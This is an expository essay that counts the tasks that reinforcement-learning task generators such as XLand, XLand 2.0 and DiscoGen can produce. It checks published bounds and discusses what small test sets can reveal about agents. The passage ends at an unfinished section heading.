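# Counting the tasks a generator can make, and what a finite test set can show about them

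## The counting argument and its premises

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by rewarding it for what it achieves in an environment, usually a simulation. Many of these environments contain a task generator, a program that builds tasks by choosing and combining parts according to rules. A task is one complete problem for the agent to solve, and the task space is the set of all tasks the rules allow. Its size, N, can be in the billions or far larger. Researchers score the agent on a test set of n tasks kept out of training, where n ranges from a few dozen to several thousand.

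The sampling fraction, n divided by N, is the share of the task space that the test set contains. Because N is so large, this fraction is very close to zero, which naturally suggests that a score on such a test set cannot mean much. The counting argument is that intuition written out as a series of premises. All but one of them are arithmetic, and the argument depends on the one that is not.

### What goes into an XLand task

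XLand is a simulated 3D playground that DeepMind presented in 2021. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the paper on its second version, defines a task as a game, a world and a list of the policies of any co-players. The original paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), gives the details.

The world is the state of the simulation at the start. It has a landscape of tiles on a rectangular grid, with ramps between levels and four walls around the edge. It also contains movable objects (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, in black, purple or yellow) and up to three players. Each object and player has a starting position. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other, the tagging gadget, removes an object or a player from the world for three seconds.

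The game gives each player a goal built from predicates, which are statements about the simulated world that are true or false at each moment, such as "I hold the purple sphere" or "the opponent sees me". Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and a goal is one or more options joined by "or". An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes at real speed, and a player earns a reward of 1 for each timestep when its goal is true. Players never see each other's goals, only their own.

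In XLand, a task also includes the policies of its co-players, the other players. A co-player's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. From the agent's side, co-players are part of the environment, and a change in how they act can change what the agent ought to do.

Stooke and colleagues give a good example of how the same goal can require different behavior depending on the world and the co-player. The agent's goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow sphere, and one co-player has the same goal. In an open world with both spheres in view, the agent should walk to the nearer one. If walls block the view, it has to remember the route. If the only visible sphere is on a higher floor, it may have to move another object to get up there. If the co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent's best option is the yellow one. If the co-player hunts the agent with the tagging gadget,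 the agent should start by hiding or by tagging it first.

### Why the parts multiply

Any of these worlds can go with any game and any co-players, so the number of tasks is a product. Stooke and colleagues write the task space as a Cartesian product, the set of all ways to take one item from each of several lists. For a game with k players the count is

(number of worlds) × (number of goals)ᵏ × (number of policies)ᵏ⁻¹

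because every player needs a goal, and every player except the agent under test needs a policy.

A toy generator makes it easier to see how such products behave. Suppose it has 100 goals for the agent, 100 layouts and 100 co-players, with one co-player in each task. It can make 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tasks. (This ignores the co-player's own goal, and 100 choices there would multiply the total by 100.) We test the agent on 1,000 tasks, a sampling fraction of one in a thousand. Adding one more layout would add 10,000 tasks.

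If the number of co-players rises to a billion, N becomes 10¹³. That many co-players are possible because a co-player can be a neural network, and any small change to the network's weights gives a slightly different policy. With the same agent and the same 1,000 test tasks, the sampling fraction drops to one in ten billion.

Real generators behave in the same way. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, publish the formula for theirs, DiscoGen, which asks AI agents to invent components of machine-learning algorithms. In almost every one of its subject areas the number of tasks is

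6 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 6 is three ways of scoring times two starting points, and b is the number of alternative software set-ups. The agent may have to write any non-empty subset of the m components, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 possibilities. Each of the d datasets is used for development, used for the final check or left out, which gives 3ᵈ assignments, minus those that leave development or the final check without data. Adding a component roughly doubles the count, and adding a dataset roughly triples it. The total over 14 areas is 99,299,115,384 tasks, 98% of which come from a single area with 17 datasets.

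### The argument in four premises

Put as carefully as its defenders could wish, the counting argument runs:

1. N is the product of the numbers of parts.
2. Testers can run only n tasks.
3. The sampling fraction n/N is therefore close to zero.
4. A test informs us only about the task tested, or about few others.

Therefore we learn little about the agent from the test set.

Premise 1 needs a small correction where the rules forbid some combinations, as DiscoGen's do, but this does not change the scale. Premise 2 depends on the budget. At one second per task, a tester could run all of the small toy's million tasks in less than twelve days, but the large toy's 10¹³ tasks would take more than 300,000 years. In practice n is small. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) surveys ten public benchmarks for AI agents and finds between 45 and 607 tasks in each. DiscoGen's fixed test set has m + 1 tasks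 per area, or about 74 in total, which is less than one in a billion of the tasks DiscoGen can generate. Stooke and colleagues judged XLand's task space "prohibitively large" and used 11,746 test tasks. Premise 3 follows by division.

Unlike premises 1 to 3, premise 4 concerns how an agent's results on different tasks are related, and counting cannot establish it. Suppose one agent works from a giant table with a separate, unrelated entry for every task. Its success on one task is then no evidence of how it will do on any other particular task. Suppose a second agent's success depends only on the goal, so that it either masters a goal in every layout and against every co-player or fails at it everywhere. In the small toy, one test of this agent is enough to determine its results on 10,000 tasks, and 100 tests, one per goal, cover all of them. In the large toy, each test covers 10¹¹ tasks,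 and the same 100 tests are still enough. Premises 1 to 3 hold equally for both agents, but the conclusion is about right for the first and badly wrong for the second.

Real agents fall in between, and the evidence is mixed. The example of the purple and yellow spheres supports premise 4, since the best behaviour there changes with each part of the task. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the company's public account of XLand, states more generally that small changes in the components sometimes change the challenge a great deal.

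The results of training are evidence against the assumption that success on one task has no bearing on success on others. DeepMind reports that each agent of the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, a tiny share of XLand's task space, and then earned some reward in every computer-generated test task except a handful that humans could not solve either. If the assumption held, those 3.4 million tasks could not have prepared the agent for tasks it had never met. "Some reward" is a low bar, since it can mean only one timestep out of 900, but an agent that worked from unrelated table entries would not be expected to clear it so regularly.

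In DiscoGen, Goldie and colleagues ranked their agents on each test task and compared the rankings, which gives a rough measure of how much a result on one task tells us about others. The mean correlation was about 0.4, where 0 would mean that the ranking on one task carries no information about the ranking on another and 1 would mean that the two always agree. Some pairs of tasks were negatively correlated. The main comparison covers only three language models, so the rankings are coarse, and a ranking of agents doesn't show which tasks each agent fails. Still, a mean correlation of 0.4 is hard to reconcile with the strict reading of premise 4, on which a test informs us only about the tested task. It is compatible with the looser reading, which adds "or about few others", but that leaves open how many others a test informs us about.

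*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find what they assume. Established methods accept that nobody can test everything, but they work only if testers can divide up the space of behaviour, describe it by parameters or otherwise bound it well enough for a sample to represent the whole. For example, a tester may sort inputs into classes, each expected to produce one kind of behaviour, and try one input from each class.

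Richard and colleagues think that AI agents undermine the practice of grouping inputs into classes and testing a sample from each, but their reason differs from the counting argument. In their hypothetical example, a military planning system proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance team between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force commits itself. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignment" and tests only one of them may miss the disastrous reassignment. The classes are wrong, and they would still be wrong if there were only a few dozen possible reassignments. Richard and colleagues themselves attribute the difficulty less to a larger input space than to testers' weaker grasp of what the system may do. A generator like XLand gives the tester a clear set of task parameters, but the agent's failures may not follow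 them.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

Software engineers met this reasoning long before machine learning did. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), asked how anyone could know that a piece of hardware worked. His university had installed a machine whose documentation promised a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each integer can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. This too is a product of two lists. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, and Dijkstra put the time for trying them all at more than 10,000 years. (At 20 microseconds each it comes to about 11,400.)

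A multiplier is a favorable case for exhaustive testing. *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) holds that exhaustive testing from the outside is possible only for functions without memory on finite domains, and a multiplier computes such a function. XLand's agents have memory, and their actions depend on what they have seen so far in the episode. If exhaustive testing is infeasible for the multiplier, it is also infeasible for these agents.

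Dijkstra also made a point that people usually leave out of the counting argument. The multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications during its working life, but we require it to get all of them right because we do not know in advance which few we will need. The same applies to agents. An agent that plays a million tasks in the large toy encounters only one in ten million of those available.

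Dijkstra then asked what sampling can do. He argued that as long as we treat the multiplier as a black box, we can only test a feasible number of pairs, and whole classes of critical multiplications may go untested. He found that unsatisfactory given the reliability he wanted. He needed each component to be highly reliable because errors compound. If a program has a thousand components and each is correct with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 37%. He concluded that our only hope is to take the structure of the mechanism into account. He ended the passage with a corollary, his well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

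A multiplier that works by adding shifted copies of one number uses the same adding circuit for an enormous number of different pairs. Someone who knows this can tell that a test on one pair is also evidence about all the others that use that circuit. Examining a system's internal structure is therefore a way to find out that premise 4 of the counting argument is false.

Sources disagree about how far this approach can be applied to neural networks. *Testing System Intelligence* maintains that only black-box testing currently applies to them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise holds that verification can prove the absence of defects in traditional systems but not in AI systems. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists formal verification among the sources of worst-case guarantees, but warns that such guarantees are hard to obtain at scale and rest on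 assumptions about the environment. On either view, anyone testing a large agent today relies mostly on black-box testing.

### Impossible is not the same as uninformative

Dijkstra's calculation supports the conclusion that nobody can test every case, and hence that testing a black box cannot prove it correct. This follows from the first three premises. The counting argument's further conclusion, that testing some of the cases is uninformative, also depends on premise 4. People often confuse the two conclusions, perhaps because both sound like "you can't trust the tests".

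*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) comes close to doing so. It correctly objects that hunting for dangerous capabilities can never make you sure that a system is safe. It then asks what we learn when a red team, a group hired to provoke bad behaviour, finds nothing, and replies with Carl Sagan's line that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A search that finds nothing doesn't prove absence, but it is evidence of absence whenever it had a real chance of success. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a certain defect, and expects the test set to expose such a defect half the time. After a clean run, the probability of the defect falls from one half to one third, so the tester has learned something but is still far from sure.

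How much a tester learns from a clean run depends on the chance that the test set would have exposed the defect. If a defect shows on exactly one task in the whole space, a randomly chosen test set exposes it with probability n/N, the sampling fraction. In the large toy, that is one in ten billion, so a clean run barely changes the tester's opinion. The sampling fraction is the right number to use for this kind of defect, but the counting argument treats every defect as if it were of this kind.

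Someone can reject the argument and still distrust test results. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) severely criticise AI testing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, but they accept what premise 4 denies, that an AI system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. They object that a poor score may reflect how the testers used the system. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, worry instead about systems that keep producing new behaviour after the test, so that nobody can list the possible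 failures in advance and what testers saw early on may stop being representative. Both problems would remain even if testers could run all N tasks.

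## Counting XLand's tasks and the fraction a test set reaches

To calculate N for XLand, we need the numbers of worlds, games and co-players. Stooke and colleagues publish counts of the worlds and games, and they list the co-players they tested with. The products, fractions and running times below are new calculations based on those figures. Some of the published totals do not match the formulas printed beside them, so we go through the derivations step by step.

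### Worlds

The published example is a world of 9 by 9 tiles. Each of the 81 tiles sits at one of six levels. It can be flat, a ramp facing one of four ways, or a diagonal piece facing one of four ways. That makes 6 × 9 = 54 possibilities per tile and 54⁸¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁴⁰, ways to fill the grid. This is the upper bound in the paper's appendix. (The formula in the body of the paper lacks an exponent on the number of tile types. Taken as printed it would give only about 10⁶⁴, so it is probably a misprint.)

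Nearly all of those grids would make useless worlds, with ramps that lead nowhere and floors that nobody can reach. Stooke and colleagues therefore count only worlds that contain a region covering at least half the area, where a player can get from any point to any other and cannot fall out. They have no exact count of these, but they get a lower bound from a neat construction:

1. Take every other tile in each direction. In a 9 by 9 world this leaves a 5 by 5 pattern of 25 tiles.
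2. Give each of the 25 tiles any of the six levels. There are 6²⁵, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, ways to do this.
3. Fill the 40 tiles that lie directly between two tiles of the pattern. If a player should be able to go both ways, put a ramp there. If the player can only drop from one side to the other, put a flat tile at the greater height.
4. Fill the remaining 16 tiles with the highest floor.

A finished world meets the requirement if a player can get from each of the 25 tiles to every other. Stooke and colleagues drew 200,000 patterns at random and found that about 0.07% passed, which gives 6²⁵ × 0.0007, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ worlds.

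Rotating or reflecting a square layout gives up to eight versions of it. Counting these as one world means dividing by 8, which leaves about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ worlds. Stooke and colleagues report more than 10¹⁶ after this correction, but their inputs give that many only before it. Sampling error is too small to explain this factor-of-four gap. A pass rate of 0.07% means that about 140 of 200,000 patterns passed, and a count of 140 has a standard error of about 12, or 8%. A factor of four hardly matters on this scale, but the smaller figure is safer to use.

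The size of the world matters much more. Before any correction for symmetry, the same method gives about 300,000 worlds of 5 by 5 tiles, 5 × 10²³ of 11 by 11 and 8 × 10³² of 13 by 13. The 13 by 13 estimate is very uncertain, because the published pass rate of 0.0006% corresponds to roughly one successful pattern in the whole sample. XLand's generator picks each world's dimensions before it fills the grid, so the total number of worlds depends on the maximum size allowed.

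These figures count only landscapes, not starting positions or gadgets. Every computer-generated test world contains twelve objects, one for each combination of colour and shape. If we record positions only to the nearest tile, and allow only the 65 tiles that the construction guarantees a player can reach, the twelve objects and two players have 65¹⁴ possible arrangements. The players also have four possible pairs of gadgets. Including both starting positions and gadgets would multiply the number of worlds by about 10²⁶.

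### The stock of predicates

The number of games depends on how many predicates there are to build goals from. XLand has four relations: near, see, on and hold. Stooke and colleagues list 212 predicates made from them, and the list can be checked by counting:

- "Hold" links 2 players to 9 objects, which gives 18 predicates. (Goals never mention slabs, so 9 of the 12 combinations of colour and shape remain.)
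- "Near" works the same in both directions. It gives 36 pairs of objects and 18 pairs of a player and an object, or 54 predicates. The list has no predicate for two players being near each other.
- "See" gives 36 pairs of objects. It has a direction when a player is involved, which adds 36 predicates for a player and an object and 2 for the two players, or 74 in all.
- "On" links 11 objects and players to 6 colours of floor, which gives 66.

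The total is 18 + 54 + 74 + 66 = 212. The paper's text gives five floor colours, but the list uses six. With five, the total would be 201.

None of the 212 predicates is a negation, but XLand's goals use negations freely. In hide and seek, for example, the hider's goal is that the opponent does not see it. Each predicate can therefore appear in a goal either as it is or negated, which makes 424 building blocks.

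### Two bounds on the number of games

Stooke and colleagues prove a lower and an upper bound on the number of games that reward players differently. Let k be the number of players, o the number of options in each goal, c the number of predicates in each option, and a the number of available predicates with negations included. C(x, y) stands for the number of ways to choose y things out of x. The number of games is at least

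(1/k!) × [(1/o!) × P]ᵏ

where P is the product, for i from 1 to o, of C(a/2 − i × c, c) × 2ᶜ. It is at most

C(a, c)^(k × o)

The upper bound is simpler. A game has k × o options, and each option is a choice of c predicates out of a. This bound overcounts because it counts the same options in a different order as a new game.

The lower bound counts only goals in which no predicate appears twice. The designer fills one option after another from the predicates still unused and may negate each predicate chosen, which gives the factor 2ᶜ. Dividing by o! avoids counting the same options again in a different order. Dividing by k! counts two games as one if they give the same goals to different players.

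We still need to show that these goals differ. For any two of them, one has an option that the other lacks. When every predicate in that option is true and every other predicate is false, the goal with that option gives a reward and the other doesn't, so the goals are different. The theorem assumes that players can satisfy each predicate independently of the rest, which makes this case possible.

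(The printed formula has two small oddities. It sets aside c predicates too many at each step, which lowers the bound by less than a factor of two in the example below. The version in the appendix also has an extra exponent, which would push the lower bound to about 10¹⁰⁷, far above the upper bound, so it must be a misprint.)

The published example has two players, three options per goal, three predicates per option and 200 predicates. With a = 200, the three choices in the lower bound are

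- C(97, 3) = 147,440
- C(94, 3) = 134,044
- C(91, 3) = 121,485

Multiplying each by 8, taking the product and dividing by 3! gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ goals. Squaring that and halving the result gives about 2 × 10³⁴ games. The upper bound is C(200, 3)⁶ = 1,313,400⁶, or about 5 × 10³⁶.

For this same example, Stooke and colleagues report more than 10³⁷ games, which is above their own upper bound. The likely cause is the treatment of negations. The theorem's a includes them, but the 200 appears to be a rounded version of the 212 predicates in the list, which contains none. If the 200 leaves negations out, a should be 400, and both bounds rise:

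| | 200 includes negations (a = 200) | 200 excludes negations (a = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, lower bound | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Two-player games, lower bound | 2 × 10³⁴ | 1 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Two-player games, upper bound | 5 × 10³⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁴² |

The published figure probably came from putting 212 into the upper bound, which gives 1.5 × 10³⁷ games and 3.8 × 10¹⁸ goals. Stooke and colleagues report "more than" 10³⁷ games and 10¹⁸ goals. If so, they treated an upper bound as a lower bound and left out the negations. Their claim about the number of games is still correct, because the lower bound is above 10³⁷ when negations are included.

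### The product

For the smallest total that these published bounds allow, take 2.5 × 10¹⁵ worlds, 2 × 10³⁴ games and the seven co-players in DeepMind's test set. The product is

2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 2.1 × 10³⁴ × 7 ≈ 4 × 10⁵⁰ tasks

which is roughly the number of atoms in three Earths.

The test set consists of 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent plays each pair with each of the seven co-players, which makes 1,678 × 7 = 11,746 tasks. The sampling fraction is therefore about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill, but these barely change the fraction.

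With a = 400 instead of 200, N rises to about 2 × 10⁵⁶ and the fraction falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁵³. Whether "200 predicates" includes negations therefore changes the fraction by a factor of about half a million, even though the agent, the test set and the simulator stay the same.

Counting only seven co-players is also a choice. They include one that never moves, one that acts at random, and agents trained on simpler tasks, but XLand's formal definition allows any policy as a co-player. Even a simple kind of co-player, one that replays a fixed script regardless of what happens, has a huge number of versions. A player has 2,100 possible actions at each of 900 timesteps, so there are 2100⁹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹⁹⁰, scripts. If we counted each as a separate co-player, N would be about 5 × 10³⁰³⁹, and nearly all of that number would come from co-players whose aimless movements differ slightly.

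### The games that DeepMind could actually generate

The lower bound on games has a more serious problem than misprints, because none of the 2 × 10³⁴ games it counts could have appeared in the test set. It counts goals with three options of three predicates each, and no predicate may repeat, so every goal uses nine different predicates. But Stooke and colleagues limited their test games to six different predicates across all the players' goals. They generated the training games in a similar way.

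We can count the games that do respect the limit. There are about 1.2 × 10¹¹ ways to choose six predicates from 212. An option uses one, two or three of the six, each plain or negated, which gives 12 + 60 + 160 = 232 possible options. A goal has one, two or three different options, so there are

232 + 26,796 + 2,054,360 = 2,081,388

possible goals. A two-player game needs a goal for each player, which gives about 4.3 × 10¹² pairs. Multiplying by the choices of predicates gives at most 5 × 10²³ two-player games. This is a generous count, since it includes some games more than once and others that no generator would keep.

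The recipe in the paper's appendix is narrower still. The program draws three predicates at random and makes the other three by changing the colours of the objects in the first three. "Hold the purple sphere" might become "hold the yellow sphere". There are at most 216 ways to reassign three colours within each of three shapes, so the program can reach about 3.4 × 10⁸ sets of six predicates, and about 1.5 × 10²¹ games.

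With the same worlds and co-players as before, the six-predicate limit lowers N to about 9 × 10³⁹, which raises the sampling fraction to about 10⁻³⁶. The full recipe lowers N to about 3 × 10³⁷ and raises the fraction to about 5 × 10⁻³⁴. Both fractions are still extremely small, but the recipe alone has removed thirteen orders of magnitude from what had looked like the smallest available count.

There is the same gap between the definition and the program for three-player games. With a = 200, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 10⁵¹ three-player games, about seventeen orders of magnitude more than for two players. The program, however, starts from a two-player game, builds the third goal by mixing options from the other two, and negates some of the predicates at random. Even if the third goal could be any of the 2,081,388 above, this would multiply the number of games by only about two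 million.

The right count depends on what we mean by the generator's rules. If we mean the formal definition of XLand, N has no upper limit, because the definition doesn't even cap the number of players. If we mean the program that DeepMind ran, the program's limits count as rules. The second meaning seems more relevant to a test, because a tester who draws tasks from the program can never draw tasks outside those limits. Someone worried about how the agent would handle richer goals will reasonably prefer the first.

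### How much a faster simulator would help

DeepMind trained each final-generation agent on 3.4 million tasks. That is about 290 times as many as the test set contains, but still only about 10⁻⁴⁴ of the 4 × 10⁵⁰ possible tasks.

The agent trained for 200 billion steps on these tasks. At 900 steps per episode, that is about 220 million episodes, or an average of 65 per task. Each agent trained on eight of Google's TPU chips at about 50,000 steps a second, so 200 billion steps would take about 46 days.

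Suppose we used the same rate for testing. One pass through all 11,746 test tasks would take about three and a half minutes. A year of continuous running would cover

50,000 × 31.5 million ÷ 900 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁹ tasks

with one episode for each. One episode may not settle much, because the agent chooses its actions with some randomness. When Stooke and colleagues decided whether a task was suitable for training, they ran ten episodes of it for each policy they compared. With ten episodes per task, a year of running would cover about 180 million tasks.

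Even the larger figure is only about 5 × 10⁻⁴² of 4 × 10⁵⁰. Testing all of them would take about 2 × 10⁴¹ years at 50,000 steps a second. That is how fast one agent trained in 2021, not a limit on how fast a simulator can run. But even a billion copies of a simulator a million times faster would take about 2 × 10²⁶ years, which is more than 10¹⁶ times the age of the universe. No plausible improvement in hardware changes the conclusion for this N.

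### "Billions of tasks"

In its public account of XLand, DeepMind describes the generator as a way "to include billions of tasks in XLand". The figure of 4 × 10⁵⁰ is consistent with that description but more than forty orders of magnitude larger.

DeepMind doesn't explain the figure, but it may come from the training data. The same account reports that each final agent played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. If every one of those games could be played in every one of those worlds, there would be 2.8 billion combinations, and the agent would have trained on roughly one in 800 of them.

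Whatever the origin of the 2.8 billion figure, a tester running 50,000 steps a second could try that many combinations against one co-player in about nineteen months. Premise 2, that testers can run only a small part of the task space, would then depend on their time and budget. If N is around 10⁵⁰, or even 10³⁷, running more than a small part is physically impossible. People can reach opposite conclusions about exhaustive testing in "XLand" because the name refers both to a finite collection of worlds and games and to the rules that produced it.

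### XLand 2.0 and its production rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* introduces a second version of XLand. Most of the variety now comes from production rules, which change what happens in the world. The goals are much simpler than in the first version. Each is a single predicate or its negation, with no "and" or "or", and predicates no longer include floors.

A production rule has a condition and a list of objects. For example, if the condition is that a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both disappear when a player brings them together, and the listed objects appear in their place. A player whose goal is to hold an object that doesn't exist yet must find the right sequence of combinations to create it. The generator can also hide some or all of the rules, so the player has to discover them by trial and error.

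The paper puts the number of tasks at 10⁴⁰ or more. It describes this as an order-of-magnitude lower bound, and lists the ingredients: four shapes, three colours, seven predicates, up to five production rules with up to three new objects each, seven ways to hide information, and up to 20 objects in the scene. It doesn't show how they combine, but a simple attempt comes out close:

- There are 12 kinds of object, so a predicate about two objects has 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008 forms. The goal is one of these, and so is the condition of each rule.
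- A rule can produce any collection of up to three objects, and there are 455 such collections. This makes about 460,000 possible rules and, if their order doesn't matter, about 1.7 × 10²⁶ sets of five.
- There are about 2.3 × 10⁸ ways to choose up to 20 starting objects from the 12 kinds.

Multiplying the numbers of goals, rule sets and starting objects gives about 4 × 10³⁷ combinations. If the generator picks one of the seven ways of hiding information for the whole task, the total is about 3 × 10³⁸. If it picks one separately for each rule, the total is about 6 × 10⁴¹. The published figure of 10⁴⁰ lies between these two totals.

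This count leaves out the landscape. Each XLand 2.0 task also has a world, which comes from the same procedure as in the original XLand. Including the 2.5 × 10¹⁵ layouts of 9 by 9 tiles would raise N from 10⁴⁰ to more than 10⁵⁵. So although the published 10⁴⁰ is less than the 4 × 10⁵⁰ worked out above for the original, it doesn't show that the second version is smaller.

The researchers tested their agent on 1,000 generated tasks and 58 hand-written ones. The generated tasks make up at most 10⁻³⁷ of the task space, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵³ if we include landscapes. For training, the researchers prepared a fixed pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. At 50,000 steps a second, one attempt at each task in the pool would take between 1.2 and 4.8 years, depending on how long the attempts last. The agent cannot have trained on most of the pool, because its 100 billion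 training steps allow at most 1.3 billion episodes, even at the shortest length the rules permit.

The researchers also trained agents on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks, and models of the same size scored higher on the test tasks after training on the larger pool. The smaller pool is 2 × 10⁻³² of the 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the larger is 2.5 × 10⁻³⁰. Both fractions are so close to zero that they give no reason to expect a difference in scores.

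### Generators with continuous settings

XLand's landscapes are easy to count because they consist of tiles. Many other generators draw positions and shapes from continuous ranges, so the count depends on how finely we measure. One example is GoalCycle3D, the environment in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The researchers built it to train agents that learn a route by watching an expert. Like XLand, it combines a world, a game and a set of co-players.

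Each world contains several coloured spheres, and a player earns a reward for visiting them in the right cyclic order, which it has to discover. The reverse order also works, so n spheres allow (n − 1)!/2 different games: 3 for four spheres, 12 for five and 60 for six. A tester could quickly run all 75.

The number of worlds depends on how precisely we record positions. Each world is a square between 16 and 37 metres across, with bumpy ground, obstacles and randomly placed spheres. In a world 20 metres across, recording positions to the nearest metre gives each sphere 400 possible places, so five spheres have about 10¹³ arrangements. Recording them to the nearest ten centimetres gives each sphere 40,000 places and the five about 10²³ arrangements. (Both figures ignore the rule that spheres may not overlap.) The finer measurement makes the task space ten billion times larger, although most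 of the added tasks differ by less than an agent's width.

Another way to count tasks is by random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices a program makes, so that the same seed always produces the same result. XLand's procedure for generating worlds starts from a seed. With all other settings fixed, a program that takes a 32-bit seed can produce at most about 4.3 billion different worlds, one for each possible seed, even if its rules allow more. A 64-bit seed raises the limit to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Counting seeds describes what the program can actually output, but the count depends on the seed's length in bits, which has nothing to do with how varied the tasks are.

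DiscoGen, with 99 billion tasks, is at the low end of the range. Its fixed test set makes up about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of them, a fraction some 10²⁷ times larger than the one for XLand 2.0. This fraction is also sensitive to small changes in the generator. Removing a single dataset from DiscoGen's largest subject area would cut the total number of tasks by about two thirds, so the same test set would cover almost three times as large a share of them.

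### How far the fraction moves

The table lists different ways to count two-player tasks in XLand. The test set is always the same 11,746 tasks, although it also includes some three-player games. Unless otherwise noted, each count uses 2.5 × 10¹⁵ worlds and seven co-players.

| Way of counting | N | Sampling fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Games that the appendix's recipe can produce | 3 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ |
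| Games with any six predicates | 9 × 10³⁹ | 1 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Lower bound on games, 200 predicates including negations | 4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Lower bound on games, 200 predicates excluding negations | 2 × 10⁵⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| 4 × 10⁵⁰ tasks, multiplied by starting positions and gadgets | 4 × 10⁷⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷³ |
| Upper bounds on worlds and games, negations extra | 2 × 10¹⁸³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸⁰ |
| Lower bound on games (negations included), every scripted co-player | 5 × 10³⁰³⁹ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰³⁶ |

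The row with both upper bounds is an extreme case because it includes all the broken landscapes that XLand's rules would reject. Without that row and the scripted co-players, the fraction varies by 39 orders of magnitude. It varies by 146 orders with the upper bounds and by about 3,000 with the scripted co-players. By comparison, testing continuously for a year instead of three and a half minutes would raise the fraction by five orders of magnitude.

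## What counts as a different task

The counts of XLand tasks so far range from 3 × 10³⁷ to 5 × 10³⁰³⁹ for the same simulator. Each is a count of task descriptions, found by multiplying numbers of parts, as the counting argument's first premise requires. But two descriptions can be of the same problem. A program may also be unable to output most of what its rules allow, and some of what it does output may be impossible to solve. These are reasons to think N is too large, so we should check how much smaller it should be.

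### Goals that read differently and reward the same thing

Stooke and colleagues call two XLand goals equivalent if they give the same reward in every state of the simulation. "See a purple sphere or don't see a purple sphere" is equivalent to "hold a yellow cube or don't hold a yellow cube", because both are always true. Most duplicates differ only in word order. The list of 212 predicates would have 302 entries if it included both orders wherever the order makes no difference.

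With 200 predicates, there are 200⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰, ways to write a goal with three options of three predicates. Reordering the predicates within each option, and the options themselves, gives 6⁴ = 1,296 ways to write the same goal. Dividing by 1,296 gives an estimate of about 4 × 10¹⁷ different goals, only twice the proven minimum of 2 × 10¹⁷, so reordering explains nearly all the possible duplication. The totals in the previous section that start from this minimum already exclude duplicates.

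The minimum relies on the theorem's assumption that the predicates are independent, which may not be true. If a player can hold only one object at a time, "hold the purple sphere and hold the yellow sphere" is never true, so it is equivalent to every other impossible goal.

Two goals can also pose the same problem without having equivalent rewards. A goal that is always true and one that is always false have opposite rewards in every state, but every policy is optimal for both. DeepMind removed both kinds from the test set. Conversely, an agent might treat two equivalent goals differently, because it receives each goal as a list of predicates and options. XLand's agents are partly protected against this. Their network turns each predicate into a list of numbers, adds these lists within each option, and then adds up the options. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so reordering a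 goal doesn't change the result. Two always-true goals made from different predicates may still produce different results.

### Recolouring

XLand's designers also exploit a symmetry between colours. Searching for a game with a chosen level of competitiveness takes a lot of computation, so to get more games of the same kind, they permute the colours of the objects in one they already have. This gives up to 3! × 3! × 3! = 216 versions of a game, though many games have fewer. A game that mentions only one sphere has three versions, and hide and seek, which mentions no objects, has one.

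The rule that keeps test games out of training treats all these versions as one game. The program rejects any training game that matches a test game, even if the match appears only after recolouring. (A game that differs from a test game in a single predicate usually counts as new, and the agent may train on it.)

Under the same counting rule, the minimum of 2 × 10³⁴ two-player games falls to about 10³². The sampling fraction rises from 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Getting the number of games down to a billion would take about eleven independent symmetries, each as large as this one.

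It's also unclear that a recoloured game is the same problem, because recolouring changes the goals but not the world. If the agent has to be near a purple sphere and starts next to one, it only needs to stand still. If the goal is changed to a yellow sphere, and that sphere is on another floor, the agent has to go and find it. To pose the same problem in new colours, we would have to recolour the world too.

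Even then, a black sphere might be harder to spot than a yellow one, because the agent works from an image and XLand's lighting varies from world to world. Stooke and colleagues say only that colours "should have negligible effect on the complexity of a task". A tester can check this by running the agent on a few hundred tasks and on fully recoloured copies of them.

### What the program can output

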